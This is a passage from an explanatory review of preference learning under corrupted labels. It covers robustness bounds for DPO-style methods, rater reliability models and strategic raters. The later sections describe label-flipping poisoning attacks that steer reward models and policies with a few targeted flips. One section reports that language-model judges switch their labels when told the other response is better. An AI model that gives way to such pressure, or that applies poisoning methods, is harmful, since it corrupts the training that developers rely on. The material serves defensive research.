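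The weaker assumption is a limit on K. The learner considers all the weights that fit the data nearly as well as the trimmed estimate, and uses gradient descent to search for the least favourable ones. At each step, it runs an existing algorithm for learning a policy from corrupted data. That algorithm returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so the learner must estimate the gradient by perturbing the weights at random. Errors in the estimated values become larger errors in the gradient, and the bound worsens from √α to α^(1/4), or from 0.22 to 0.47 at α = 5%. The theorem also requires on the order of d⁵/α³ comparisons. Ignoring constants, that is 800 million for ten features and α = 5%.

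For the third result, Mandal and colleagues designed an algorithm that also returns the average features of the policy's responses. These averages are the gradient, so the learner no longer has to infer it, and the bound is √α again. The result also assumes a limit ν on the "generalized coverage ratio", which measures how hard it is to reconstruct the comparison policy's average features from those in the data. With ν = 1, the data requirement in the same example falls to about 4 million comparisons.

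Zhou and colleagues found an error in an earlier version of the proof for uniform coverage. The proof needed a lower bound on the curvature of the logistic loss, but used the curvature at a reward gap of zero, where it is largest. Correcting this adds a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

The version dated 1 July 2026 fixes that step without citing the criticism. Its theorem now includes a factor of e^(2L), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors, but its summary table still omits the factor. The new step assumes that no reward gap exceeds L. Elsewhere, the paper allows weights as long as √d, so gaps could reach L√d. With 100 features and L = 1, the gap could be 10. The curvature there is 0.000045, but the proof assumes it is at least 0.034, so the factor may still be too small.

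*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to several agents, each with its own preference label on every comparison. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This requires a dataset that covers both the equilibrium and every change a single agent could make from it, which researchers call unilateral coverage. Data on the equilibrium alone aren't enough. For example, if two cars always wait for each other at a junction, the data can't show whether one would do better by going first.

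Under unilateral coverage, the agents' total possible gain from changing their policies grows with √α. Under uniform coverage, it grows almost linearly with α, but the theorem includes a factor of e^H for sequences of H steps. That factor is about 22,000 for ten steps and is missing from the summary table. Finding the equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues give a faster algorithm that keeps the √α bound but finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions through a shared signal.

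### Beyond linear rewards

*SquareχPO*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, drops the assumption that rewards are linear. It starts from χPO, a variant of DPO that builds pessimism into the margin. For each response, DPO uses ln u, where u = π/π_ref, while χPO uses u + ln u. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, DPO reaches a margin of 2.20 by making the preferred response 3.5 billion times as likely relative to the rejected one. χPO needs a factor of only 20 if the rejected response's probability doesn't change. The policy therefore stays much closer to the reference model, and χPO's guarantee needs coverage of only the comparison policy.

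SquareχPO then replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss on probabilities. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the loss is (1 − p)², which never exceeds 1. Apart from a constant and the different margin, this is the Hölder-DPO loss with its parameter set to 1. At a margin of m = −5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.013, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. The average loss is still lowest when p equals the true probability, so unlike the sigmoid loss, it preserves the strength of a preference.

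The theorem covers any class of policies that isn't too complex and contains the best policy under χPO's penalty. Under Huber contamination, the loss is of order

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √D · [√α + √(ln P/n)],

where rewards run from 0 to R, V limits the reward gaps that the policies can imply, and P is the number of candidate policies. D is the comparison policy's average value of π/π_ref. It is 1 if the policy equals the reference model, and 10,000 if the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times.

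With random flips at a known rate instead of contamination, only the sampling term remains, so the loss goes to zero as data accumulate, unlike in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for neural networks. But the exponential factor is still there. With R = 1, V = R and D = 1, the corruption term at α = 5% is 1.7, although the largest possible loss is 1. The term falls below 1 only if α is under 1.8%, and realistic values of D would make that limit much lower.

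The table collects the bounds for a single agent, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the adversary can change | Coverage assumed | Corruption term | Sampling term or data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, no pessimism | Labels | Uniform, ξ | α/(γξ) | 1/(γξ√n) |
| Linear reward with pessimism | Labels | Comparison policy, K | √(dKα)/γ | d√(K/n)/γ |
| DPO with corrected loss | Labels | Every policy, K_max | B√(K_max · α)/γ, where B limits the policy's weights | B√(K_max · d/n)/γ |
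| Trimmed likelihood | Labels and responses | Uniform, ξ | e^(2L) · √d · α^(1−o(1))/ξ | n above a polynomial in d, divided by α² |
| Trimmed likelihood, inferred gradient | Labels and responses | Comparison policy, K | d√(Kα)/γ + d^(3/4) · (Kα)^(1/4) | n above d⁵/α³ |
| Trimmed likelihood, direct gradient | Labels and responses | Comparison policy, K and ν | νd^(3/2) · √α/γ | n above d⁴ν⁴/α² |
| SquareχPO | Labels, by Huber contamination | Comparison policy, D | e^(2R) · (V/R) · √(Dα) | e^(2R) · (V/R) · √(D · ln P/n) |

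### What is known to be optimal

Under uniform coverage, linear growth of the loss with α is the best possible. A 2022 paper on learning from numerical rewards proved that an adversary can always force a loss proportional to α, and learning from comparisons is at least as hard. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/ξ in front of α is also unavoidable. Their evidence is that the 2022 lower bound is dα, which has the same form as α/ξ when ξ takes its largest possible value, 1/d.

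Without uniform coverage, nobody has closed the gap between the upper bound of √α and the lower bound of α. At α = 1%, the bounds differ by a factor of ten. The adversary who corrupts a whole topic doesn't settle whether the gap can be closed, because if the topic makes up a share α of the prompts as well as of the comparisons, a policy that is wrong only on that topic loses at most αB. Nika and colleagues leave open whether weaker coverage makes a larger loss unavoidable.

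The effect of random flips is better understood. Without an adversary, a proven lower bound matches the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the sampling term. Under uniform coverage, the same factor on tampering after randomization is only a conjecture, although researchers have proved it for the simpler problem of estimating an average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the square root of this factor is enough when coverage is not uniform. SquareχPO achieves the square-root factor under Huber contamination, but strong contamination allows worse attacks.

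SquareχPO's √α may also be improvable. Huber contamination shifts the expected share of votes on any pair by at most α, so a sharper analysis of the squared loss could plausibly give a bound linear in α. Nearly all known guarantees for learning from comparisons contain an exponential factor like 1/γ, but that doesn't prove the factor is unavoidable.

### When no reward fits the honest labels

All these bounds assume that some reward function explains the honest labels. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank three responses differently: A, B, C in the first group, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. Two-thirds of labellers then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but no reward function can match all three majority preferences.

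The learned rewards then depend on which pairs labellers compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and puts A's reward 1.39 above C's, although two-thirds of labellers prefer C to A and none of the labels are wrong. A policy that starts out equally likely to produce A or C and is trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 would produce A about a million times as often as C.

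*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences are from fitting any reward. For three responses A, B and C, it adds up the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is a difference in rewards, so the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The "triangle-curl" is the average of the squared sum over random triples of responses, and it is zero exactly when some reward fits all the preferences.

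Preferences can violate the model without forming a cycle. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires 84% to prefer A to C. If only 70% do, and each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives 64%, 64% and 76%, which identifies the preferred option in each pair but misstates all three percentages.

Wills and colleagues proved that a larger model can't remove this kind of error. The best reward has a higher average logistic loss than a predictor that can treat each pair separately, and the excess is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. For the three groups, with responses drawn independently and equally often, the lower bound is 0.018, the upper bound is 0.040, and the actual excess is 0.038.

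The results concern prediction. Wills and colleagues judge a policy by the share of comparisons in which training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. They don't bound the reward the policy loses, because that loss is undefined without a true reward. The share falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), so an excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. Even a share of 100% doesn't guarantee better answers, because training can shift probability from both responses to a third that nobody compared.

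Wills and colleagues also review work from 2026 on the limits of these models. Jing Dong and colleagues separate the error caused by a model's limited capacity from the error caused by cycles in pooled preferences, like the cycle in the three groups. Paul Gölz and colleagues measure what is lost when a single policy has to serve people who each follow a different Bradley–Terry model. Aditya Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when one reward fits everybody, if the language model is too restricted to represent it.

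Wrong labels can produce the same effects. In the earlier example with gaps of 1.4 between C and D and between D and B, random flips at ε = 0.1 reduced both gaps to 1.055. They would reduce the gap of 2.8 between C and B to 1.77. The sum around the triangle is then 0.34 instead of zero. A positive triangle-curl in real data therefore doesn't show whether the honest preferences violate the model or someone has corrupted the labels.

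A developer could treat the violation itself as corruption, but the resulting guarantee would be very loose. A three-way tie would produce the same two-thirds majorities as the cycle if a Huber adversary replaced a third of the labels. At α = 33%, SquareχPO's corruption term is 4.3 for rewards between 0 and 1, even with perfect coverage.

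## When it is known who gave each label

The methods described so far treat labels as anonymous, but developers can usually record who gave each label, ask several raters about the same pair and check some answers themselves. An adversary who wants to corrupt many labels then has to recruit many raters or give many wrong labels under one name, where developers could notice the pattern.

### What a majority vote is worth

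Suppose a comparison has one right answer, and each rater gets it wrong independently with probability ε. The majority of three raters is wrong if two or all three of them err, which happens with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 10.4% when ε = 0.2.

| Raters | Majority wrong, ε = 0.2 | Majority wrong, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% |
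| 21 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

With N raters, the error is at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))^N. This falls exponentially with N, but slowly when ε is near one-half.

The raters' errors have to be independent. If 21 raters all copy one person who is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is also wrong 20% of the time. If confusing instructions mislead everybody on 5% of pairs, adding more raters can't bring the error below 5%.

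When only some raters collude, the damage depends on who assigns the pairs. Suppose colluders make up 10% of the raters, and each pair gets five votes. If software assigns the pairs at random, the colluders have a majority on 0.9% of them. If raters choose their own pairs, the colluders can put three votes on each target and decide one pair in six. With one label per pair, they could decide only one in ten, so repeated labels can help an adversary who picks the targets.

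Replacing the votes with their majority also discards the strength of the preference. If 70% of honest labellers prefer A, the majority vote of 21 of them will favour A 97% of the time. A reward model trained on such majorities would learn a reward gap of 3.6 between A and the alternative instead of 0.85, so it is better to train on the individual votes.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

If the raters' flip rates are known, the best vote gives each rater a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the rater's flip rate. A rater who errs 5% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and can outvote seven raters who err 40% of the time, whose weights are 0.41 each. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, trace the usual way of estimating these rates to Dawid and Skene. Their 1979 model includes, for each rater, an unobserved table of how often the rater gives each answer for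 each true answer. The algorithm estimates the true answers from the current tables, re-estimates the tables from those answers and repeats.

It needs no answer key because agreement between raters carries the information. If two raters err independently with rates ε₁ and ε₂, and they agree on a share a of the questions, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

Three raters give three such equations, enough to find three flip rates. If the first and second agree 86% of the time, the first and third 68%, and the second and third 66%, the rates are 5%, 10% and 30%. Rates of 95%, 90% and 70% fit equally well, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that most raters do better than chance.

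These equations give the wrong flip rates when raters collude. Suppose two raters submit identical answers that are wrong 30% of the time, and an honest third rater is wrong 10% of the time. Each colluder then agrees with the honest rater 66% of the time, and solving the equations gives a flip rate of zero for the colluders and 34% for the honest rater.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, brought the idea to comparisons. It estimates the items' scores and the raters' reliabilities together, so honest disagreement on close pairs needn't count as error. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, did the same for language models in work that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their version for DPO uses the formula for random flips with a separate flip rate ε_j for each rater j:

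1. It sets every rater's flip rate to a starting value, 0.1 in the main experiments.
2. For each label, it computes the probability that the label is correct, w = σ(m + ln((1 − ε_j)/ε_j)).
3. It updates the language model to reduce wℓ(m) + (1 − w)ℓ(−m), which is label smoothing with a separate rate for each label.
4. It moves each rater's flip rate toward the average of 1 − w over that rater's recent labels, then returns to the second step.

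A label at m = −3 has an 83% chance (w) of being correct if its rater has a flip rate of 1%, but only 31% if the rate is 10% and 7% if it is 40%. Each label pushes its margin up by w − σ(m), which is positive whenever the rater's flip rate is below one-half, so RE-PO discounts suspect labels from such raters but never reverses them. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w turns training toward the opposite preference.

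Cao and colleagues proved that the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already gives the true preference probabilities, and so has nothing left to learn. Without the assumption about the model, reversed preferences can fit the labels equally well, as with random flips. They acknowledge that RE-PO could fail if it started from a badly misaligned model.

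The experiments involved training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measuring their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. UltraFeedback's labels don't identify raters, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one rater. MultiPref has 227 identified human raters.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral | 28.5% | 35.5% |
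| UltraFeedback | Llama | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The largest gain is on the data without rater identities, so it can't come from telling raters apart. It also depends on tuning, since the figure of 35.5% falls to about 31% when the starting flip rate is 0.01, 0.25 or 0.45 instead of 0.1. On MultiPref, the comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't show how much of any gain comes from knowing who gave each label and how much comes from discounting labels that contradict the model.

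A controlled test is better evidence that the method can tell raters apart. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, made two copies of a dataset to represent two raters, and added random errors to one copy. The estimated reliability of that rater fell along with its true reliability, while the estimate for the other rater stayed steady. The errors were independent, as the model assumes, so the test did not cover collusion.

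Dawson and Polikar use raters' identities differently, for datasets where each example has only one label. They train a separate model to imitate each rater, use every model to label the whole dataset, and combine the labels as votes. An adversary who floods the dataset with labels then gets only one vote per example, but can get more by opening more accounts. They tested this on images of digits.

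### When most raters are adversaries

If more than half the raters may be corrupt, the developer can't identify the honest group from agreement alone. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves this with an attack in which the adversary creates a group of raters who behave exactly like the honest ones, except that they have shuffled the items. Both groups are equally consistent, but a few judgments by someone the developer trusts can be used to tell them apart.

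In their setting, n raters score n items, and a manager wants to find the best share s of the items. A fraction α of the raters may collude and know how the honest ones behave. The honest raters err independently, and their average ratings match the manager's. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 99%, the manager can find a set of the right size whose average quality is within τ of the best possible, if

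- each rater scores on the order of 1/(s(1 − α)³τ⁴) random items, and
- the manager scores on the order of ln(1/((1 − α)sτ))/(sτ²) items.

Neither number grows with n, and α can be above one-half. The honest raters form a cluster containing a share 1 − α of all raters, and at most 1/(1 − α) separate clusters of that size can exist. If 80% of raters are corrupt, the manager has at most five clusters to check. Two raters seldom score the same item, so the algorithm can't find clusters by comparing raters directly. It estimates every rater's list of top items at once, under a constraint that limits how many different patterns the lists can follow. It then keeps the lists that best match the manager's scores.

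The guarantee mainly describes how the number of ratings scales. For α = 80%, s = 10% and τ = 0.1, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings per rater and about 6,200 by the manager, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per rater can be lowered, but the manager's number is close to the minimum when honest raters are no more common than good items. A more general version lets honest raters be harsher or more lenient than the manager, provided they broadly agree on which items are better.

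Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended the approach to many estimation problems. Their "list-decodable" learner returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. One theorem covers strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least κ in every direction. For any t up to one-half, the learner can return at most 1/((1 − t)(1 − α)) candidates, one of which is within a distance of order

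(S/κ) · √(ln(2/(1 − α))/(t(1 − α)))

of the best parameters for the honest data. S measures how much the honest examples differ from one another in the direction where they differ most. With α = 80% and t = 1/2, the list has at most ten candidates.

Returning a list of candidate answers gets past the one-half barrier because the learner doesn't have to pick one. Corrupt data that resemble the honest data can shift the estimate only a little, and corrupt data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. The adversary can therefore add false candidates to the list but can't remove the true one.

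Choosing among N candidates then takes on the order of ln N verified examples. Suppose two candidate rewards disagree about a topic, so that honest labellers would choose response A in 90% of the topic's comparisons if the first reward were right and in 10% if the second were. Taking the majority of three trusted labels on the topic identifies the right candidate 97% of the time. If the topic covers 1% of the data, a random sample needs about 300 trusted labels to include three on it, so it is better to find where the candidates disagree and collect trusted labels there.

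The theory doesn't yet give a useful guarantee for reward models. The logistic loss on a comparison isn't strongly convex, so only Charikar and colleagues' more general bound applies, and they call it "essentially vacuous" for classification with this loss. The bound is of order 1/√(1 − α), which is at least 1, while a model that gives every label even odds has a loss of only 0.69.

Knowing who gave each label may offer a way around this. A developer could fit reward weights separately for each rater and treat each rater's weights as one data point. Charikar and colleagues' result for estimating an average would then apply if the honest raters' weights have bounded variance. The result requires about d/(1 − α) raters for d features, or 20,480 raters for 4,096 features when 80% of the raters are corrupt (α = 0.8).

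Trusted labels are expensive, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to check unvetted users. It uses known performance differences between language models to estimate each user's reliability, then filters and weights the preferences accordingly.

### Asking the same question again

In online learning, a developer can also repeat a comparison. If an adversary can flip at most C of the N answers to one question, the observed share is off by at most C/N. In the earlier example of 70 votes in 100 with ten flips allowed, the reward gap could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.39. With 700 votes in 1,000 and the same ten flips, the range is 0.80 to 0.90. But if the adversary can always flip 10% of the answers, repetition doesn't narrow the range.

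Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, built a defence on this principle. It comes from Lifeng Lai's group, as does the work with Ni on protecting the worst outcomes. Their learner compares each new sequence of actions with a fixed reference N times, unless its earlier data already settle the reward. It then raises the share a of votes for the new sequence to

a + (1 − a) · C/(C + N),

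which gives options that an attacker may have suppressed a better chance. C now limits the flips on each repeated comparison, and the total over the whole run has no separate limit. Yang and colleagues proved that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy if N is large enough. The required N grows in proportion to C once C is large, but below a certain level the defence needs no more labels than learning from honest raters does.

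That level is very low. In the grid-world simulation, the formulas give 8 trillion labels per comparison and 5 million flips, or one flip in about 1.6 million labels. The defended learner took the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended learner that was not attacked. Flips this rare barely change the average, so the test shows little about the defence.

The attack in the same paper has no such limit. It makes every sequence outside the attacker's target policy look worthless, and it switched the undefended learner from moving right to moving down. Asking the raters again doesn't help if one person can answer for all of them.

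### Is the rater wrong or just different?

A reliability model measures how often a rater disagrees with the other raters or with the language model. A person with unusual values may disagree as often as a careless or dishonest one.

Suppose 20% of raters disagree with the rest on 30% of comparisons because they have different values. A model fitted to the majority's view assigns each of these minority raters a flip rate of about 30% and a voting weight of 0.85. If the other raters each have a flip rate of 5% and a weight of 2.94, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 7%. Minority raters lose influence on every topic, including any they know more about.

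This may be happening in MultiPref. Cao and colleagues found that most of its raters had high estimated reliability, but some had much lower estimates whatever starting rate the researchers chose. They describe the second group as noisy, but raters with unusual tastes would also get low estimates. RE-PO did seem to find real mistakes in two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the answer marked as preferred named the right category but then rambled about unrelated problems. RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct.

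Asking a rater the same question again helps to distinguish careless answers from firmly held ones. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what a person wants, to genuine preferences, and argue that developers should work out where answers fall on it before combining them. Consistency can't distinguish dissent from sabotage, however, because a committed liar will usually repeat an answer, as will someone with a settled minority view.

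Trusted labels don't solve the problem either, because they reflect the values of whoever supplies them. In their theorem, Steinhardt and colleagues define a reliable rater as someone who broadly agrees with the manager. Charikar and colleagues' method is more helpful to minorities because it produces a list of candidate rewards. Each group above a chosen size can have its own candidate on the list, and a developer can look at all of them before deciding which views to discard.

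A developer who keeps the groups separate still has to combine their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive rules that maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The limit on losses protects a minority that reports its preferences honestly, but it may give raters a reason to overstate their losses.

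### Raters who want to steer the model

A strategic rater lies only when lying brings the model closer to what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one incentive to lie. When developers pool labels from people with different preferences, the learned reward can rank responses by the Borda count, which is the number of other responses that a response beats, summed over people.

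Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With one point for each comparison a response wins, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two B supporters start choosing C over A, A falls to 6 points and B wins. They have corrupted only their comparisons between A and C, and still answer honestly when comparing A with B.

Raters can also exaggerate. Suppose a policy has to be either detailed or concise. Two raters each gain 1 from detail and lose 1 from concision, while a third loses 1.5 from detail and gains 1.5 from concision. Detail gives a total of 0.5, so it is the better policy. But the learner can infer the strength of a preference only from how consistently the rater chooses. If the third rater picks the concise answer 95% of the time, when honest labelling would give 82%, the apparent strength doubles to 3 and the learner chooses concision.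 It can't distinguish this rater from one whose preference really is that strong, in which case concision would be the better policy.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can reduce the average reward almost to zero even when nearly the largest possible reward was available. The rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

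A learning rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof rule achieves at most 1/k of the best average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the learning rule as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater does badly if all the others want the opposite, and choosing from a fixed pair does badly if both options are nearly worthless.

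To avoid this limit, they assume that a policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Their algorithm estimates each rater's reward weights, takes the median for each feature and chooses a policy pessimistically, allowing for errors in the estimates. Exaggerating a weight doesn't move the median, so in the example the median weight on detail is +1 whether the third rater reports −1.5 or −3.

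With n labels per rater and d features, a rater can gain at most an amount of order √(d/n) by misreporting, times a factor for coverage. The policy's suboptimality gap is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with another coverage factor on the second term. For ten features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32, and making the second term equally small takes a million labels from each rater.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more raters join. If two-thirds of a population have a weight of +1 and one-third have a weight of −3, the median stays at +1 while the average is −0.33. The rule then ignores a minority with strong preferences because it can't distinguish them from people who exaggerate.

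Wojtowicz and colleagues get exact strategyproofness in a narrower setting, where the model chooses between two answers to each query and the developer already has each rater's reported weights. The developer can hold a separate vote on each query. With only two answers and utilities that add up across queries, no rater gains by voting for the answer they like less. The developer can also use random dictatorship, which follows one rater chosen by lot. A single model can replace this lottery and give every rater the same expected benefit, exactly or as closely as the developer wants. Neither rule gives extra weight to raters who care more.

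Payments can reveal how much people care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several schemes, including some based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges people for the loss that their reports impose on others. In the example, switching to concision changes the other two raters' total from +2 to −2, so the third rater would pay 4. The switch is worth 6 to a rater with a true strength of 3 but only 3 to one who is exaggerating, so only the first would gain by paying for it, even though their labels look the same.

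Charging raters who change the outcome requires payments and a common scale for rewards, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Collusion can also defeat the scheme, because if two raters each exaggerate enough, neither changes the outcome alone, so neither pays.

The survey also covers ways to pay raters for truthful answers that nobody can check. The simplest scheme pays two raters when their answers match, which discourages careless clicking. But a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by guessing what the majority will say.

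## Measured damage from random and targeted flips

In theory, label flips chosen by an adversary can do far more harm than the same number of random flips. Most experiments on trained models support this, but one important result suggests the opposite. Nearly all of these models have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What accuracy hides

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random flips have surprisingly little effect on accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and reported that accuracy fell little until 30–40% of them were wrong. At 30%, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. A model that keeps 79% of a 70% peak is right in only 55% of comparisons, while random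 guessing would be right in 50%.

The models' predicted probabilities changed much more, moving toward 50% as the flip rate rose. The formula for random flips predicts this, because such flips shrink reward gaps without changing their sign.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this shrinkage on HH-RLHF by training two reward models with different shares of flipped labels. The average margin on clean test labels halved at a flip rate of 16% for the model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for the one with 2 billion. The 33% figure is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted to results at five flip rates, none of them between 30% and 50%. It is also higher than theory predicts. With a perfect fit, random flips at rate ε multiply every reward gap by at most 1 − 2ε, so the margin should halve by ε = 25% at the latest.

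Accuracy understated the damage from flipped labels. At ε = 0.1, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preferred response changed in 11% of test comparisons. About 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The model also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at ε = 0.3.

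To see whether this affects the answers people would get, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. Picking from more responses helped less as the flip rate rose. At 50% it didn't help at all, as had to happen, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of responses, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a developer who watched only those scores would still see steady progress.

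### Close calls or clear preferences?

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's preferred response in 40% of test comparisons. Flipping those on the pairs with the largest margins changed it in 23%, close to the 20% for random flips.

This contradicts the theory of the hedged loss, in which a worst-case labeller flips the labels with the largest margins. It also contradicts Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments, where flipping 25% of the labels, on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, defeated nearly every model. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. The logistic loss does have a larger gradient on close calls than on clear pairs that the model already gets right, but its gradient is largest on clear pairs with flipped labels. Until someone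 explains the conflict, the result is weak evidence about which labels an adversary would choose. If it holds up, honest raters' mistakes are a greater concern, because they are most likely on close calls.

### How often labellers disagree

Whether a flip rate of 16% or 33% is realistic depends on how reliable labellers are. Shen and colleagues cite older agreement rates of 73% to 76%. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement rates from a sample of 300 comparisons: nearly 80% between two people, about 80% to 90% between a person and a language model, and more than 90% between two language models.

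If every pair had one right answer and labellers erred independently, 80% agreement would imply that each labeller is wrong 11% of the time, and 90% would imply 5%. Honest differences in taste make these estimates too high, while shared mistakes make them too low. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the labellers are language models, which may have learned the same habits from similar data.

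Agreement also depends on the task. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three experts judge each comparison and raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75% by improving the instructions. High agreement can be misleading. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), pairs of language models agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. But the models judged 86% of answers fully supported, so they would have agreed at least 74% of the time by chance.

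We can't tell from these rates how many labels an adversary has changed, and asking raters to explain their choices may not help. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers, then showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and for many of the others they gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so a check that did might catch more swaps.

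Replacing people with language models as labellers creates a different weakness. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always objected. But when Wu said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Someone who can add text to a judge's prompt may therefore be able to change its labels.

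### A few chosen flips

Targeted attacks need far lower flip rates than those above. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the responses. The attacker wants the reward model to score a chosen target above or below other options. The paper used the hardest targets, promoting the option that the clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

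In a dataset of 30,000 comparisons about harmful answers, targeted flips of 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, succeeded completely in both directions. The reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, lost almost no accuracy on held-out comparisons. Random flips at the same rate would shrink small reward gaps by only 0.6%.

The attack also affected the policy. Wu and colleagues chose a response that the language model gave less than 1% of the time, flipped labels to promote it, and trained the model on the resulting rewards. The model then gave that response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% when 5% were flipped.

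So few flips were enough partly because the dataset contains many identical responses. If a response appears in a few dozen comparisons, a few dozen flips can overturn the honest majority across them. This is the earlier attack on a whole topic, applied to a single response. The attack is also narrow, and making one response score highly is much easier than changing a model's behaviour in general. The language-model experiment was run only once because it needed so much computing.

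Elsewhere the attacks needed more flips. Flipping 5% of labels gave a success rate of 100% for product recommendations, above 60% for one simulated robot and nearly 50% for video games. For two other robots, flipping 10% gave a success rate of only just over 50%. In the recommendation task, the attack needed twice as many flips to succeed completely against a linear reward model as against a neural network, so the neural network's extra flexibility made it easier to steer.

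### The fewest flips that steer a policy

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips could produce a given target reward. Their theory covers a linear reward with d fixed features. Write x for the difference between two responses' features and p for the share of labels that favour the first response. The fitted weights θ then satisfy

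sum of σ(θ · x)x = sum of px,

with both sums over all n comparisons. The labels appear only on the right, which is a list of d numbers. Any two sets of flips that change these numbers equally have the same effect on the reward, so the attacker can use the cheaper one.

Suppose length is the only feature, and labellers preferred the longer answer in three comparisons. The answers differ by 200 words in the first comparison and by 100 in each of the other two. Flipping the first label has the same effect as flipping the other two, so an adversary needs one flip instead of two. The more comparisons there are for each feature, the more substitutions of this kind are possible. If there are at least as many features as comparisons (d ≥ n) and no comparison's features are a linear combination of the others', no such substitution is possible, because every set of flips changes the fit differently.

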